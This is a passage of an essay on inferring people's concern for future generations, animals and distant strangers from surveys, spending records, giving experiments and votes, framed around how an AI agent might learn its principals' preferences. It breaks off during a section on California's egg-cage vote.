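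In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A will save 100 lives now, and programme B will save 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers varied the number of lives and the delay to estimate how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

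To turn such answers into a discount rate *r*, they assumed that a life saved *T* years from now counts for e^(−*rT*) of a life saved today. At a rate of 3%, a life saved 100 years from now counts for e^(−3), or about 0.05. An AI using that rate to choose between saving 100 people today and 1,000 people in a century would save the 100, because the 1,000 would count for only about 50, whereas at 0% it would count every life equally and save the 1,000.

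The table compares the median answers that Cropper and colleagues found with what constant rates of 3% and 0% would imply.

| Delay | Future lives equal to one now (median answer) | Yearly rate this implies | Future lives equal to one now at 3% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.2% | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% | 20 | 1 |

The implied rate falls steeply as the delay grows, so no single rate describes the answers. An AI that learned its principals' patience from short-term questions would misjudge their long-term preferences. If it applied the five-year rate of 16.8% to a century, it would conclude that one life now was worth about 20 million lives in 100 years, whereas the median person, asked directly, said 45.

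Even 45 is a doubtful measure of how much people care. Cropper and colleagues asked Washington-area respondents who always chose the present why they did so. About 31% answered that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and another 15% that the future was uncertain. These are predictions, and someone who makes them may value a future life as much as a present one. Thirty-two percent thought that one should live day by day, which does sound like caring less about the future. Parents of young children discounted lives 25 or more years away more heavily than other people did, perhaps because they most wanted to protect their children while they were young. About a tenth of respondents would rather save fewer people later than more people now.

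In his dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, the decision researcher Shane Frederick notes that much earlier research had concluded that people care much less about future generations. He asked 401 people about this in several different ways and found that their discount rates varied widely with the form of the question. People who had to name the number of future lives that would balance a given number of lives today discounted future lives less than people who chose between two programmes. Many forms of the question revealed no preference for present generations. The wording can affect whether respondents think about uncertainty, and someone thinking about future cures for cancer will give a different answer from someone comparing two deaths.

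An AI that forecasts well has a particular reason to separate how much people value future lives from what they expect to happen in the future. If it discounts future lives at 3.8% because the public seems to, and then discounts them again because it expects medicine to improve, it counts medical progress twice, since the public's rate already includes that expectation. It only needs to learn from its principals how much they value a future life that would really be lost without help, and the surveys are compatible with a discount rate of zero for such lives.

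More recent surveys mostly measure concern for future people through questions about climate change. Fabre and colleagues cite surveys in 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to contribute 1% of their income to fighting global warming. In Fabre's 2025 survey, respondents chose between two versions of the next twenty years. In one, people kept their present habits and warming reached 3°C by 2100. In the other, countries cooperated to limit it to 2°C, and the prices of heating fuel, flights and beef doubled, although lower sales taxes preserved overall purchasing power. The second won by 68% to 32%. Many of those who chose it presumably expect that they or their children will live through some of the warming, so the result is evidence of concern for the coming decades but doesn't show how people view the year 2300.

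### Animals

Fabre and colleagues also asked people which group they defend when they vote. A fifth chose "sentient beings (humans and animals)", 22% chose humans, 33% chose their fellow citizens or fellow Europeans, and 15% chose themselves and their families. The first group say they vote partly on behalf of animals, but their answer doesn't commit them to any particular policy or require them to give anything up.

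In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how society's moral concern expands, asked about a thousand American adults whether they agreed with a series of statements. About 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Economists at Oklahoma State University put the slaughterhouse question to a new sample and got nearly the same result, so the original finding was not due to an unusual sample.

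But in the Sentience Institute's poll only 33% supported a ban on animal farming. So at least 14% of respondents supported a ban on slaughterhouses but not on farming. A few may have had dairy herds or home butchery in mind. More likely, many disliked what the word "slaughterhouse" brought to mind and agreed with the statement without realizing that a ban would take nearly all meat off the shelves. When follow-up studies, including work by the research group Rethink Priorities, made the question more concrete, support for a ban fell steeply.

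Support for global redistribution held up better than support for the slaughterhouse ban. The climate plan lost 11 points among Americans who had just read mostly hostile arguments, but about half of them still supported it. The slaughterhouse ban did much worse once people considered what it involved. An agent should therefore put more trust in a principal's stated support for transfers to the poor than in her stated support for closing slaughterhouses. Her first answer to the slaughterhouse question is still informative. If she agrees with the ban, she probably dislikes the killing of animals and might be glad if the agent found her a cheap and tasty substitute for meat, but she has not asked it to stop buying meat.

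### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

There are enormous numbers of farm animals and future people, but people's survey answers change little with the number affected, which economists call insensitivity to scope. In the best-known demonstration, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

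An AI that calculated a price per bird from the first group's answers would get 4 cents. At that price, 200,000 birds would come to $8,000, about ninety times what the third group offered. The usual explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and name a sum that fits the feeling. If so, the answers show that people want somebody to help the birds, but the AI can learn almost nothing from the amounts about how it should trade birds against dollars.

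The surveys by Cropper and colleagues asked people to choose between a programme that saves lives now and one that saves lives in the future. The share who chose the present programme rose steadily as it saved more lives relative to the future one, although different people saw different ratios. Yet 38% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 4,000 in 25 years, and 47% preferred saving 100 today to saving 7,000 in a century. Some of them may discount the future very heavily. Others may have chosen the present before they read the second number, in which case its size wouldn't have affected their answer.

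The household's $5,000 has the same weakness. The household said it owed this sum to "poor people far away", of whom there are hundreds of millions, but it might have given the same figure for a single village.

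## Spending records: what people pay for others

An AI that followed revealed preferences would infer how much people care about others from their spending records. Most people look far less generous in these records than in surveys, although the size of the gap depends on what counts as giving and the amount it is divided by.

### Households

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, of which $2,237, or 2.7%, went to "cash contributions", according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Besides charitable giving, this category includes alimony, child support, political donations and the care of students living away from home (BLS, *Glossary*). In 2024, cash contributions averaged $2,292 per household, including $781 to churches and other religious organisations and $322 to charities and other organisations (BLS, *The New Year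 and household spending*, 2026). The $322 was 0.4% of household spending, slightly less than the $352 spent on tobacco.

The charity figure also varies a lot from year to year. It was $160 in 2010 and $500 in 2021. An AI that estimated its principals' generosity from the 2021 accounts would have rated it more than 50% higher than an AI that used the 2024 accounts. The pandemic probably explains more of that difference than any change in what people value.

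Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), an annual estimate that relies heavily on tax and economic data, attributes $394.2 billion of that year's giving to living individuals. That is about $2,860 per household, more than twice what households reported giving to religious and charitable bodies in the government's survey for 2024. The gap probably exists because a household survey reaches few of the very rich and asks about cash, while rich donors often give shares. If so, the survey is a better guide to what a typical household gives, while the tax data better show where most of the money comes from.

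About 5% of all US giving, or $33.02 billion, went to international affairs, slightly more than the $27.31 billion that went to the arts. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (2025) explains that the category consists of American non-profits that describe themselves as working in that field. It can therefore include groups that do little for the poor and omit a church that runs a clinic abroad. The total, which includes giving by foundations and companies, comes to about $240 per US household. The invented household that gives $300 a year to poor people far away is thus a little more generous than average.

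In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people gave 37.5% of their imaginary money to a stranger from anywhere in the world. The 5% is not a fair test of that answer because many donations go to a church, school or hospital that the donor uses, and the survey didn't offer that option.

A low figure can also come from free-riding. A woman who cares about a cause but expects a billionaire to fund it has the same bank record as someone who has never thought about it. *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026), a post by the charity monitor Give.org, reports a 2023 survey of people who had stopped donating. Among those with household incomes above $70,000, 59% agreed that people with significantly more money should give instead of them. Another leading reason people gave nothing was that they did not feel anyone had asked. An AI agent could remove that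 second obstacle by asking, but not if it only copied past payments.

### Whether giving rises with wealth

Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, report how cash contributions, income and spending changed in 2024 for each fifth of American households. The approximate levels in the table follow from those changes.

| Households by income, 2024 | Cash contributions | Share of income | Share of spending |
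|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $770 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Middle fifth | $1,920 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Richest fifth | $5,060 | 1.9% | 3.4% |

Giving falls with income when measured as a share of income and rises with it when measured as a share of spending, because rich households save much of what they earn and many poor ones spend more than they earn. Some of the poorest fifth are retired people living on savings, whose income understates their means. The averages for small groups are also noisy. In FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve, households with incomes under $15,000 contributed an average of $478 in 2023 and $723 in 2024.

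The choice of denominator matters even more for billionaires. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the world's billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion. It assumes that this wealth earns 5% a year after inflation, which would be $800 billion. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. The essay concludes that vastly greater wealth would probably not raise the share that people spend on altruistic ends by much, though it calls the evidence weak.

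Both numbers in that fraction are assumptions to some degree. At a return of 3% the share would be about 10%, and at 7% it would be 4.5%. The total for billionaires' giving is also an estimate, not a direct count of their gifts. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* starts from an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion if they gave the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group. Because the calculation assumes that giving is proportional to wealth, it can't show whether billionaires give a larger share than the others.

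Tax records provide a check on Forethought's estimate of 6%. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. In 2018–20 the group's charitable contributions came to 0.6% of their wealth and 11% of their economic income, which includes their share of the profits of companies they own. Those figures imply an income of about 5.5% of wealth, close to the return Forethought assumed, so the gap between 6% and 11% comes mostly from a difference in giving. Either the richest Americans are more generous than billionaires elsewhere, or Forethought's estimate is too low.

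Giving may also be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend or give away in a year, according to Forethought's footnotes, since they reinvest most of their income. A billionaire who earns $500 million, gives away $30 million and spends $60 million on houses and aircraft has given 6% of his income but a third of the money he spent or gave away. The other $410 million could later go to his children, to charity or to a larger stake in his company, and his accounts do not show which. Some of it will go to charity when he dies. Americans left $62.19 billion to charity in their wills in 2025, nearly 20% more than the year before, according to Giving USA.

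Americans became considerably richer between 2000 and 2025, but they did not give a larger share of their income. Give.org reports that individual giving was 2.4% of disposable income in 2000 and 2005 and 1.7% in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that growth in 2025 was strongest in the kinds of giving the wealthiest favour, such as bequests and education, while gifts from less affluent donors lagged. Economic theory gives some reasons to expect people to give a larger share once they are rich enough. The records so far support that for spending, and perhaps for the very top of the income scale, but not for income in general.

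### Governments

Rich countries also give official development assistance, which is government aid meant to promote the development and welfare of poorer countries. The members of the OECD's aid committee, mostly rich democracies, gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% in 2024 (OECD, 2026). Their aid fell 23.1% after inflation, the largest fall on record. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations' target of 0.7%. For a household earning $100,000 a year, 0.26% would be $260.

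The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9% in 2026. It uses a slightly different measure, on which aid was 0.25% of donors' income in 2025 and is projected to fall to 0.23% in 2026 and 0.21% by 2028. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025 and is projected to fall by another 11.6% in 2026. Aid for malaria control may drop by as much as 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

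Aid budgets are a poor measure of how much taxpayers care about the poor. Some of the money never leaves the donor country, because governments may count the cost of hosting refugees as aid. Governments also give some aid for strategic reasons. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including aid from EU institutions, which was more than the committee's members gave directly to all the least developed countries together. And no taxpayer can choose how much aid to give. American aid fell by 56.9% in a single year, and it is hard to believe that Americans' concern for foreigners fell nearly as much. In the survey by Fabre and colleagues, 62% of people who had just learned the true size of their country's aid budget wanted it to grow.

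A government can also be a principal, and for an agent working for a finance ministry, the budget is the revealed preference. An agent that had learned from the 2024 budget would have spent more in 2025 than the government wanted, but if it learned from the 2025 budget instead, it would treat that year's cuts as the government's lasting preference.

The American cut is also a rough test of whether private donors had been holding back because the government was paying. US aid fell by about $38 billion, to $29.0 billion. If many donors had been holding back, private giving to international affairs should have jumped. Giving USA found that it rose by 1.4% after inflation, or about half a billion dollars, roughly a hundredth of the cut. At $33.02 billion, private giving was now larger than government aid, but only because aid had fallen so much.

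This is modest evidence against the most favorable reading of the household accounts, because many donors may not have known about the cuts and others may respond later. It also doesn't rule out free-riding among donors, since each household could still see that its $300 would make no visible difference to a $38 billion shortfall.

### Money sent home

Neither set of figures includes the largest gifts to people in poor countries, which are the sums migrants send home. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than three times that year's official aid. That averages over $2,000 for each of the world's roughly 300 million international migrants, many times what the average American household gives to international charities, even though many of the senders have low-paid jobs.

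Some of the money migrants send home repays a debt or buys land for their return, but most of it supports relatives. This pattern suggests that distance alone does little to weaken people's willingness to pay. A nurse in London who sends £300 a month to her mother in Kerala can picture who receives it and would hear if the money stopped. Her account is strong evidence that she cares about one family, but it contains almost no evidence of how she regards the family next door. A faithful agent with more of her money to manage would have good grounds to send more to her mother, but would need some other reason to send anything to the neighbours.

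### What owners pay for distant years

Future people receive no remittances, and none of Giving USA's nine recipient categories is devoted to them. Economists have instead looked for purchases whose benefits arrive very late. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel identify one in the housing markets of Britain and Singapore.

In both countries, a buyer can own a home forever, as a freehold, or buy a lease for a fixed term, often between 99 and 999 years. When the lease ends, the home returns to the freeholder. A freehold and a 100-year lease on identical flats give the buyer the same use for the first century, so the extra price of the freehold is what people pay today for everything the flat will yield after that.

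If rents grow at a yearly rate *g* and buyers discount future rents at a yearly rate *r*, the share of a freehold's value that comes from rents more than *T* years away is e^(−(*r*−*g*)*T*). If *r* were 5 percentage points above *g*, rents after the first hundred years would make up less than 1% of the price, and a 100-year lease would cost practically the same as a freehold. Giglio and colleagues compared homes of similar size, type and location, using records of nearly all sales in each country, and found that 100-year leases sold for over 10% less than freeholds. A gap of 15% implies that *r* − *g* is 1.9%, and adding rent growth of 0.7% a year gives a discount rate of 2.6%. Leases with more than 700 years to run sold for about as much as freeholds, so a general dislike of leases doesn't explain the gap.

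A rate of 2.6% is lower than the 3.8% that Cropper and colleagues found when they asked people to compare lives a century apart. But a buyer who plans to sell in ten years and does not care what happens in 2150 will still pay extra for a freehold if the next buyer will, and the next buyer may be thinking of the one after that. The price can therefore reflect distant rents even if none of the buyers care about the people who will live there. So the lower rate doesn't show that people care more about future strangers when they spend than when they answer surveys.

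The purchase doesn't help those people, either. The flat will house someone in 2150 whether or not the lease has run out, and the contract decides only who collects the rent, so concern for people living then is no reason to prefer the freehold. Lease prices are good evidence of how owners value distant income, which an agent managing a family's property would need to know. But the agent can't infer from them how much of the family's money to spend on preventing a disaster that would happen after the family's line has died out.

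### Animals on the shopping bill

World meat production rose from about 70 million tonnes in 1961 to more than 350 million by the early 2020s, and production per person nearly doubled, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Farms killed over 70 billion land animals for food in 2025, by Forethought's count. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics found that American households spent an average of $1,579 on meat, poultry, fish and eggs to eat at home in 2025, 11.7% more than the year before, and another $644 on dairy products.

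Rising prices explain only some of the recent increases. Meyers and colleagues report that in 2024 spending on meat, poultry, fish and eggs rose by 21.5% while their prices rose by 2.2%. Diets rarely change that fast, so part of the jump is probably noise in the survey. The figures don't suggest that shoppers are turning away from meat, even though nearly half of American adults said in a 2017 Sentience Institute survey that they would ban factory farming.

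Sales of substitutes for animal products show the same pattern. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes them, put US retail sales of plant-based meat at about $1.2 billion in 2024, down from about $1.4 billion at the start of the decade. That was around 1% of what shoppers spent on meat. Plant-based milk had a much larger share, about a seventh of retail milk sales. But people buy oat milk because they like it or cannot digest lactose, so its sales aren't good evidence that they care about cows.

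A purchase of meat also shows only an upper limit on what the buyer would pay to spare the animal. Suppose a plant-based burger costs $1 more than a beef one, and a shopper would need another $1 to make up for the taste. If she buys the beef, sparing the cow is worth less than $2 to her. If a substitute tasted the same and cost no more, a shopper who valued sparing the cow at $1.90 would switch at once, while one who valued it at nothing would have no reason to. Shoppers also see little of how farms treat animals, and someone who buys eggs from caged hens may still vote to ban the cages.

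Donations are better evidence, because a person who loves meat can keep eating it and still give to a farm-animal charity. Americans gave $24.57 billion to environmental and animal causes combined in 2025. Roughly 95% of donations to animal charities go to groups that help pets and other companion animals, and 3% to groups that help farmed animals, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Donating to a Dog Charity?*. Even if the whole $24.57 billion had gone to animal charities, farmed animals would have received about $5 per household, around a three-hundredth of household spending on meat, fish and eggs. Neither taste nor the price of substitutes can explain that figure. Ignorance might explain some of it, since most donors have met a neglected dog but very few have been inside a chicken shed.

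## Experiments: giving with real and hypothetical money

A survey answer and a bank record differ in more than whether the money is real. The household in the earlier example named $5,000 when someone asked what it ought to give. Its $300 is the sum of a year's small decisions, perhaps made without anyone asking that question. Experiments remove most of these differences. Researchers make the same request of two similar groups, carry out one group's decisions with real money, ask the other group only to imagine the money, and compare the results. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or give and what they pay or give when the money is real.

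### The same request with real and imagined money

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed more than 500 articles and combined the results of 131 studies. Most of this research asks what people would pay for something, such as a product or a cleaner river. Estimates of how much people overstate this amount on average vary a lot. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, cites one pooled estimate of 35% and another of 200%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 results from 87 studies, finds that people overstate it by a factor of two.

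So someone who would really pay $100 might say they would pay anything from $135 to $300. Even at the top of that range, the household's $5,000 would correspond to about $1,700 in real money, which is still more than five times what it gives. The use of hypothetical money could explain part of the gap, but the rest must have other causes, such as the word "ought", free-riding, or the fact that nobody asked the household to give.

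*Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a cause closer to the household's. In it, 1,650 Americans saw the profile of a fictional charity that ran refugee camps. They tended to be more generous when asked for a hypothetical future gift than for a real one on the spot. The study concentrates on people who said they would donate and then declined to. Religious people, more educated people and people of colour were more likely to do this. The author had predicted this from research on people who falsely claim to have voted, on the theory that those who feel most strongly that they should do something are also the most tempted to say they did.

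The two requests in the refugee-camp study differed in timing as well as in whether the money was real, and delay alone can make people more generous. Islam (2022), in *Intertemporal Prosocial Choice*, combined 11 studies in which people decided about either an immediate gift or a later one, always with real money. On average, delay raised generosity by 0.22 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, but the results ranged from a slight fall to a large rise. Islam then telephoned 201 people and asked them to donate to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, either at once or a week later. The delayed gifts were somewhat larger, though the difference could easily have been chance. Some of the gap in the refugee-camp study may therefore exist because people find it easier to promise next month's money. An AI agent would often meet this problem, because many instructions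 about giving concern money that the principal doesn't have yet.

The cleanest comparisons come from the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides alone how much to give an anonymous stranger. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 people in Britain play it online with £1. The researchers paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in a second group, and nobody in the third. They expected the unpaid players to give more, because generosity cost them nothing, and to answer more haphazardly, because their answers didn't affect anyone's payment.

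Neither prediction came true. Players gave away about 42% of the pound on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups. The unpaid players' answers varied less than the other players' answers. More of the unpaid players split the money equally, and fewer gave it all away.

The researchers suspected that £1 was too little for anyone to care about, so they repeated the game with £5 and 308 new players. Players who were certain to be paid gave 31.4%, while unpaid players gave 41.1%. The hypothetical gifts were about 31% larger than the real ones, near the bottom of the range that Fitzgerald cites for payments. The unpaid answers again varied less.

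If people treat a real pound much as they treat an imaginary one, small gifts are weaker evidence of their preferences than they seem. An agent that watched its principal round up her grocery bill for charity every week would be wrong to infer from that habit how much of her savings she would give. The amount she adds is real money, but it is so small that she may be acting on the same impulse that makes people sound generous in surveys.

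Some of the unpaid players may not have known that they were unpaid. In a further experiment with 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Fewer than 30% of those who had read that payments were "hypothetical" were sure that nobody would. When the instructions stated outright that the money was not real, 70% understood. That group also gave more, £2.03 out of £5 compared with £1.64. The evidence is weak because each group had only about 100 people, but it suggests that earlier studies may have understated hypothetical bias because many of their "hypothetical" players thought they might be playing for money.

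### Narrowing the gap

Researchers have several ways to make hypothetical answers more realistic. The simplest, called cheap talk, is to warn people before they answer that most respondents overstate what they would pay. Another is to ask people afterwards how certain they are. A third is to make the survey consequential, by giving people reason to think their answers could affect what happens and what they have to pay. Penn and Hu found that all three reduce the gap. They also found that asking people to bid in an auction does little better than asking them to vote yes or no at a given price, contrary to a common belief among economists.

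The certainty question lets researchers exclude yes answers that people are unsure about. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would give $50 to a charity, but only 40 out of 100 similar people give when the money is real. The researcher asks the 60 how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 10. If 40 of them answer 8 or higher, counting only those as yes matches the real rate of giving. If only 25 answer 10, a researcher who requires complete certainty will underestimate how generous people are.

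Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, concluded that this method corrects more of the gap than cheap talk does, and that it can remove the gap entirely or even overcorrect it. Choosing the cutoff is difficult because it requires some real payments to compare with the answers. An agent could learn its principal's cutoff by observing which of her confident promises she keeps. That would work for repeated choices such as monthly donations, but not for a one-time choice such as what to leave in her will.

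In theory, people have a reason to answer a survey honestly if it is consequential, meaning that their answers could affect the outcome. Suppose a policy is worth *v* dollars to a woman and would cost her $50 in tax, and that answering yes raises the chance of its adoption by a small amount *q*. Her expected gain from answering yes is *q* × (*v* − 50). As long as *q* is above zero, however small, this gain is positive only if the policy is worth more than $50 to her, so she has a reason to answer honestly.

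Real people seem to need more than a small chance that a choice will count before they treat it as real. In the £5 dictator game, players with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4%, slightly more than those playing for nothing, so they treated an expected stake of 50p as though it were hypothetical. Fabre's surveys on global redistribution, described earlier, suggest the same, because people who came to think that large transfers were more likely did not become less willing to support them. If so, surveys have to make the consequences both possible and vivid, as instructions to an agent with access to a bank account already do.

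Fitzgerald shows why an agent can go wrong if it estimates what people would give by dividing what they say by two. An agent cannot tell from the average gap between real and hypothetical answers whether the gap is the same in every situation or for every kind of person. Suppose people really give $30 to a local charity and $10 to a foreign one, but say they would give $60 and $40. Their answers total 2.5 times what they give. Dividing each answer by 2.5 yields $24 and $16, which add up to the right total, but $16 is 60% more than people really give to the foreign charity.

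Fitzgerald reanalysed a dictator game in which some players found five euros in an envelope marked as their own, while others found the money in the other person's envelope and could move it to theirs. Overall, transfers were over nine percentage points higher when the money was imaginary. But imaginary money seemed to change the effect of the envelopes in the opposite direction by an even larger amount, although the estimate was imprecise. An agent could not have predicted this from the nine-point average alone.

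The refugee-camp experiment raises the same issue about people. If religious people are more likely to promise to give and then refuse, an agent that corrected for this accurately would give less weight to a devout principal's word than to an atheist's. Many principals would object to being discounted because of their faith, and the practice would be unfair to devout people who keep their promises. If the agent knows its principal's own history, that is a better basis for correction than the group she belongs to.

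### Paying to avoid being asked

Correcting stated preferences until they match real giving makes sense only if real giving measures what people want. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that in the usual version of the dictator game, more than 60% of players pass on some money, and the average gift is about 20% of the total. Such giving at first seemed to prove that many people want to share with strangers. John List, an American economist, noted that people outside a laboratory rarely send anonymous cash to strangers, and tested whether the rules of the game were producing the generosity.

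He gave each student and an unseen partner $5, and gave the first student $5 more to share or keep. Some students could only give, while others could also take $1 of their partner's money, or all $5 of it. In a final version they could take up to $5, but both people had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the student could do | Students | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
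|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Someone who gives a dollar when she could give nothing seems to prefer giving a dollar to giving nothing. A new option to take money might lead her to take some, but it should not lead her to give nothing, because she could already do that. Yet the option does seem to have led some students to give nothing. List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 students took the single dollar when they could, which leaves around 40% who neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the basic game. These groups are small, but the economist Nicholas Bardsley had already found that options to take made people less willing to give, in a game where players could give up to seven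 units or take up to two.

A likely explanation is that the options change what an action means, as they did for the dinner guest and the last apple. Keeping all her own money is the most selfish thing a player can do if she can only give, but it looks almost decent if she can also take the stranger's. Many players in the basic game may therefore have given to avoid looking greedy, to the experimenter or to themselves. This doesn't explain every gift, since some students still gave when they could take. When everyone had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took, so most of them respected the stranger's claim to her own earnings but didn't think they owed her any of theirs.

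An agent that had watched a principal in only one of these games would form a confident but mistaken view of her. It would conclude from the first version that she likes to share, and from the third that she would take a stranger's money. Averaging her choices across the games wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would depend on how often she had happened to face each set of options.

In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested whether people would pay to avoid deciding how much to give. They gave players $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them the chance to leave with $9 instead. If a player left, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third of the players took the offer. Staying would have let a selfish player keep all $10, or a generous one keep $9 and give the stranger $1.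 Those who left paid a dollar so that the stranger would not be disappointed in them. When the stranger would not find out about the game in any case, almost nobody paid to leave.

The same thing happened in a study published in 2012, in which Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door for two charities. Some households found a flyer on the door the day before with the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, and most of the lost gifts were under $10.

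From these results the three economists estimated, in dollars, how unpleasant people find it to refuse a fundraiser face to face. Refusing was as unpleasant as losing $3.80 if the charity was in the household's own state, and as losing $1.40 if it was outside the state. Suppose a man would get $2 worth of satisfaction from giving $5 to either charity. Giving to the local one leaves him $3 worse off and refusing leaves him $3.80 worse off, so he gives, but wishes that nobody had come. He would refuse the out-of-state charity, because that leaves him only $1.40 worse off. The estimates imply that the campaigns made the people who were visited worse off on average, not counting whatever the charities achieved with the money.

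His $5 is a revealed preference, but it mostly reveals that he dislikes refusing people. An AI agent that answered the door for him could refuse without embarrassment, and if it served him faithfully, the local charity would lose his gift. Total giving could still rise or fall, since agents could also pass requests to people whom no fundraiser reaches. Gifts made through an agent might be smaller, but they would be better evidence of what people want for others than gifts made under pressure from someone at the door.

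### What people do when giving gets cheaper

Researchers can also learn what donors want by changing the price of giving and watching how donors respond. The price of giving is what it costs a donor to get one dollar to the charity. If an employer matches every dollar, or if the tax office refunds half of every gift, the price is 50 cents. How donors respond to price matters for forecasts about AI, because better technology could lower the price of helping someone far below today's.

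Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. The average elasticity was −1.75, meaning that charities received about 1.75% more for each 1% fall in the price of giving. The average was −2.44 for matching and −0.73 for rebates.

An elasticity of −1 would mean a fixed outlay. Someone who budgets $100 for a charity pays $100 whatever the price of giving, and if the price halves, the charity gets $200. With an elasticity weaker than −1, donors keep part of the saving. The average of −1.75 is stronger than −1, which on this reading would mean that donors spend more of their own money when it goes further.

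That reading is unsafe because of how Clochard and colleagues calculated the average. Where a paper did not report an elasticity, they divided the proportional change in the charity's receipts by the proportional change in price. If a match halves the price for our donor with her fixed $100, the charity's receipts rise by 100% and the price falls by 50%, so the result is −2. A fixed outlay can therefore appear as −1 in one estimate and −2 in another, and −1.75 lies between them.

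A better test is how the amount donors pay out of their own pockets, after any refund, changes with the price of giving. If donors spend a fixed amount, this elasticity is zero by either method. The average was −0.09, with a margin of error from −0.32 to 0.14. So when giving gets cheaper, people on average spend about the same amount of their own money, and the charity gets the benefit of the lower price. The same result follows from models in which people devote a fixed share of their budget to others.

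Journals may be more likely to publish striking results. Correcting for this weakened the elasticity of charities' receipts to −1.12 and raised the out-of-pocket figure to 0.22, which would mean donors keep a little of the saving. Results also varied so much between experiments that the next one could plausibly show almost no response, or one more than twice the average.

The average hides a difference between matches and rebates that a consistent donor would not show. A dollar-for-dollar match and a 50% rebate offer her the same choices. If she wants the charity to have $100, she can give $50 and have it matched, or give $100 and get $50 back. But people in the experiments seem to have thought mainly about the amount on the cheque, which responded to price about equally under both schemes. A $100 cheque gets the charity $200 and costs the donor $100 with the match, but gets the charity only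 $100 and costs the donor $50 with the rebate.

An agent that infers from such gifts how much its principal cares about the charity will conclude that she cares a great deal if her employer matches donations, and much less if her government gives tax refunds for them. The difference between gifts under the two schemes was smaller outside the laboratory, where many subjects had donated before and may have known that the schemes were equivalent. Instead of relying on the principal's experience, an agent can more easily tell her what the charity would receive and what she would pay in each case, and ask which outcome she wants.

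These experiments differ greatly from a world in which AI has made help very cheap. Most of the experiments cut the price by half or less. Clochard and colleagues distinguish 28 studies within the 26 papers. In 15 of them, people gave away money the researchers had just handed them, and only two were specifically about poverty. If people still gave a fixed amount after a much larger fall in price, and AI cut the cost of preventing a death from malaria by 90%, the household's $300 would protect ten times as many people, and the household would not want to give more.

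## Votes: when people choose for everyone at once

In the experiments on giving, people decided only what to do with their own money. A voter helps choose a rule that will bind everyone, including her, if her side wins. A vote is therefore a real choice, and economists can infer preferences from it as they do from purchases. But the same people often vote one way and buy another. The vote–buy gap is the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it. The best-studied example is eggs in California.

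### Californian eggs

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which required the state's farms to give laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. Malone and Lusk (2016) report that 63.5% voted for it, although cage-free and organic eggs had made up less than 10% of the state's egg sales. The legislature later extended the rule to eggs from other states, and it took effect in 2015. Farms could comply with larger cages. Regulators asked for 116 square inches per hen, about a quarter more than a sheet of letter paper.

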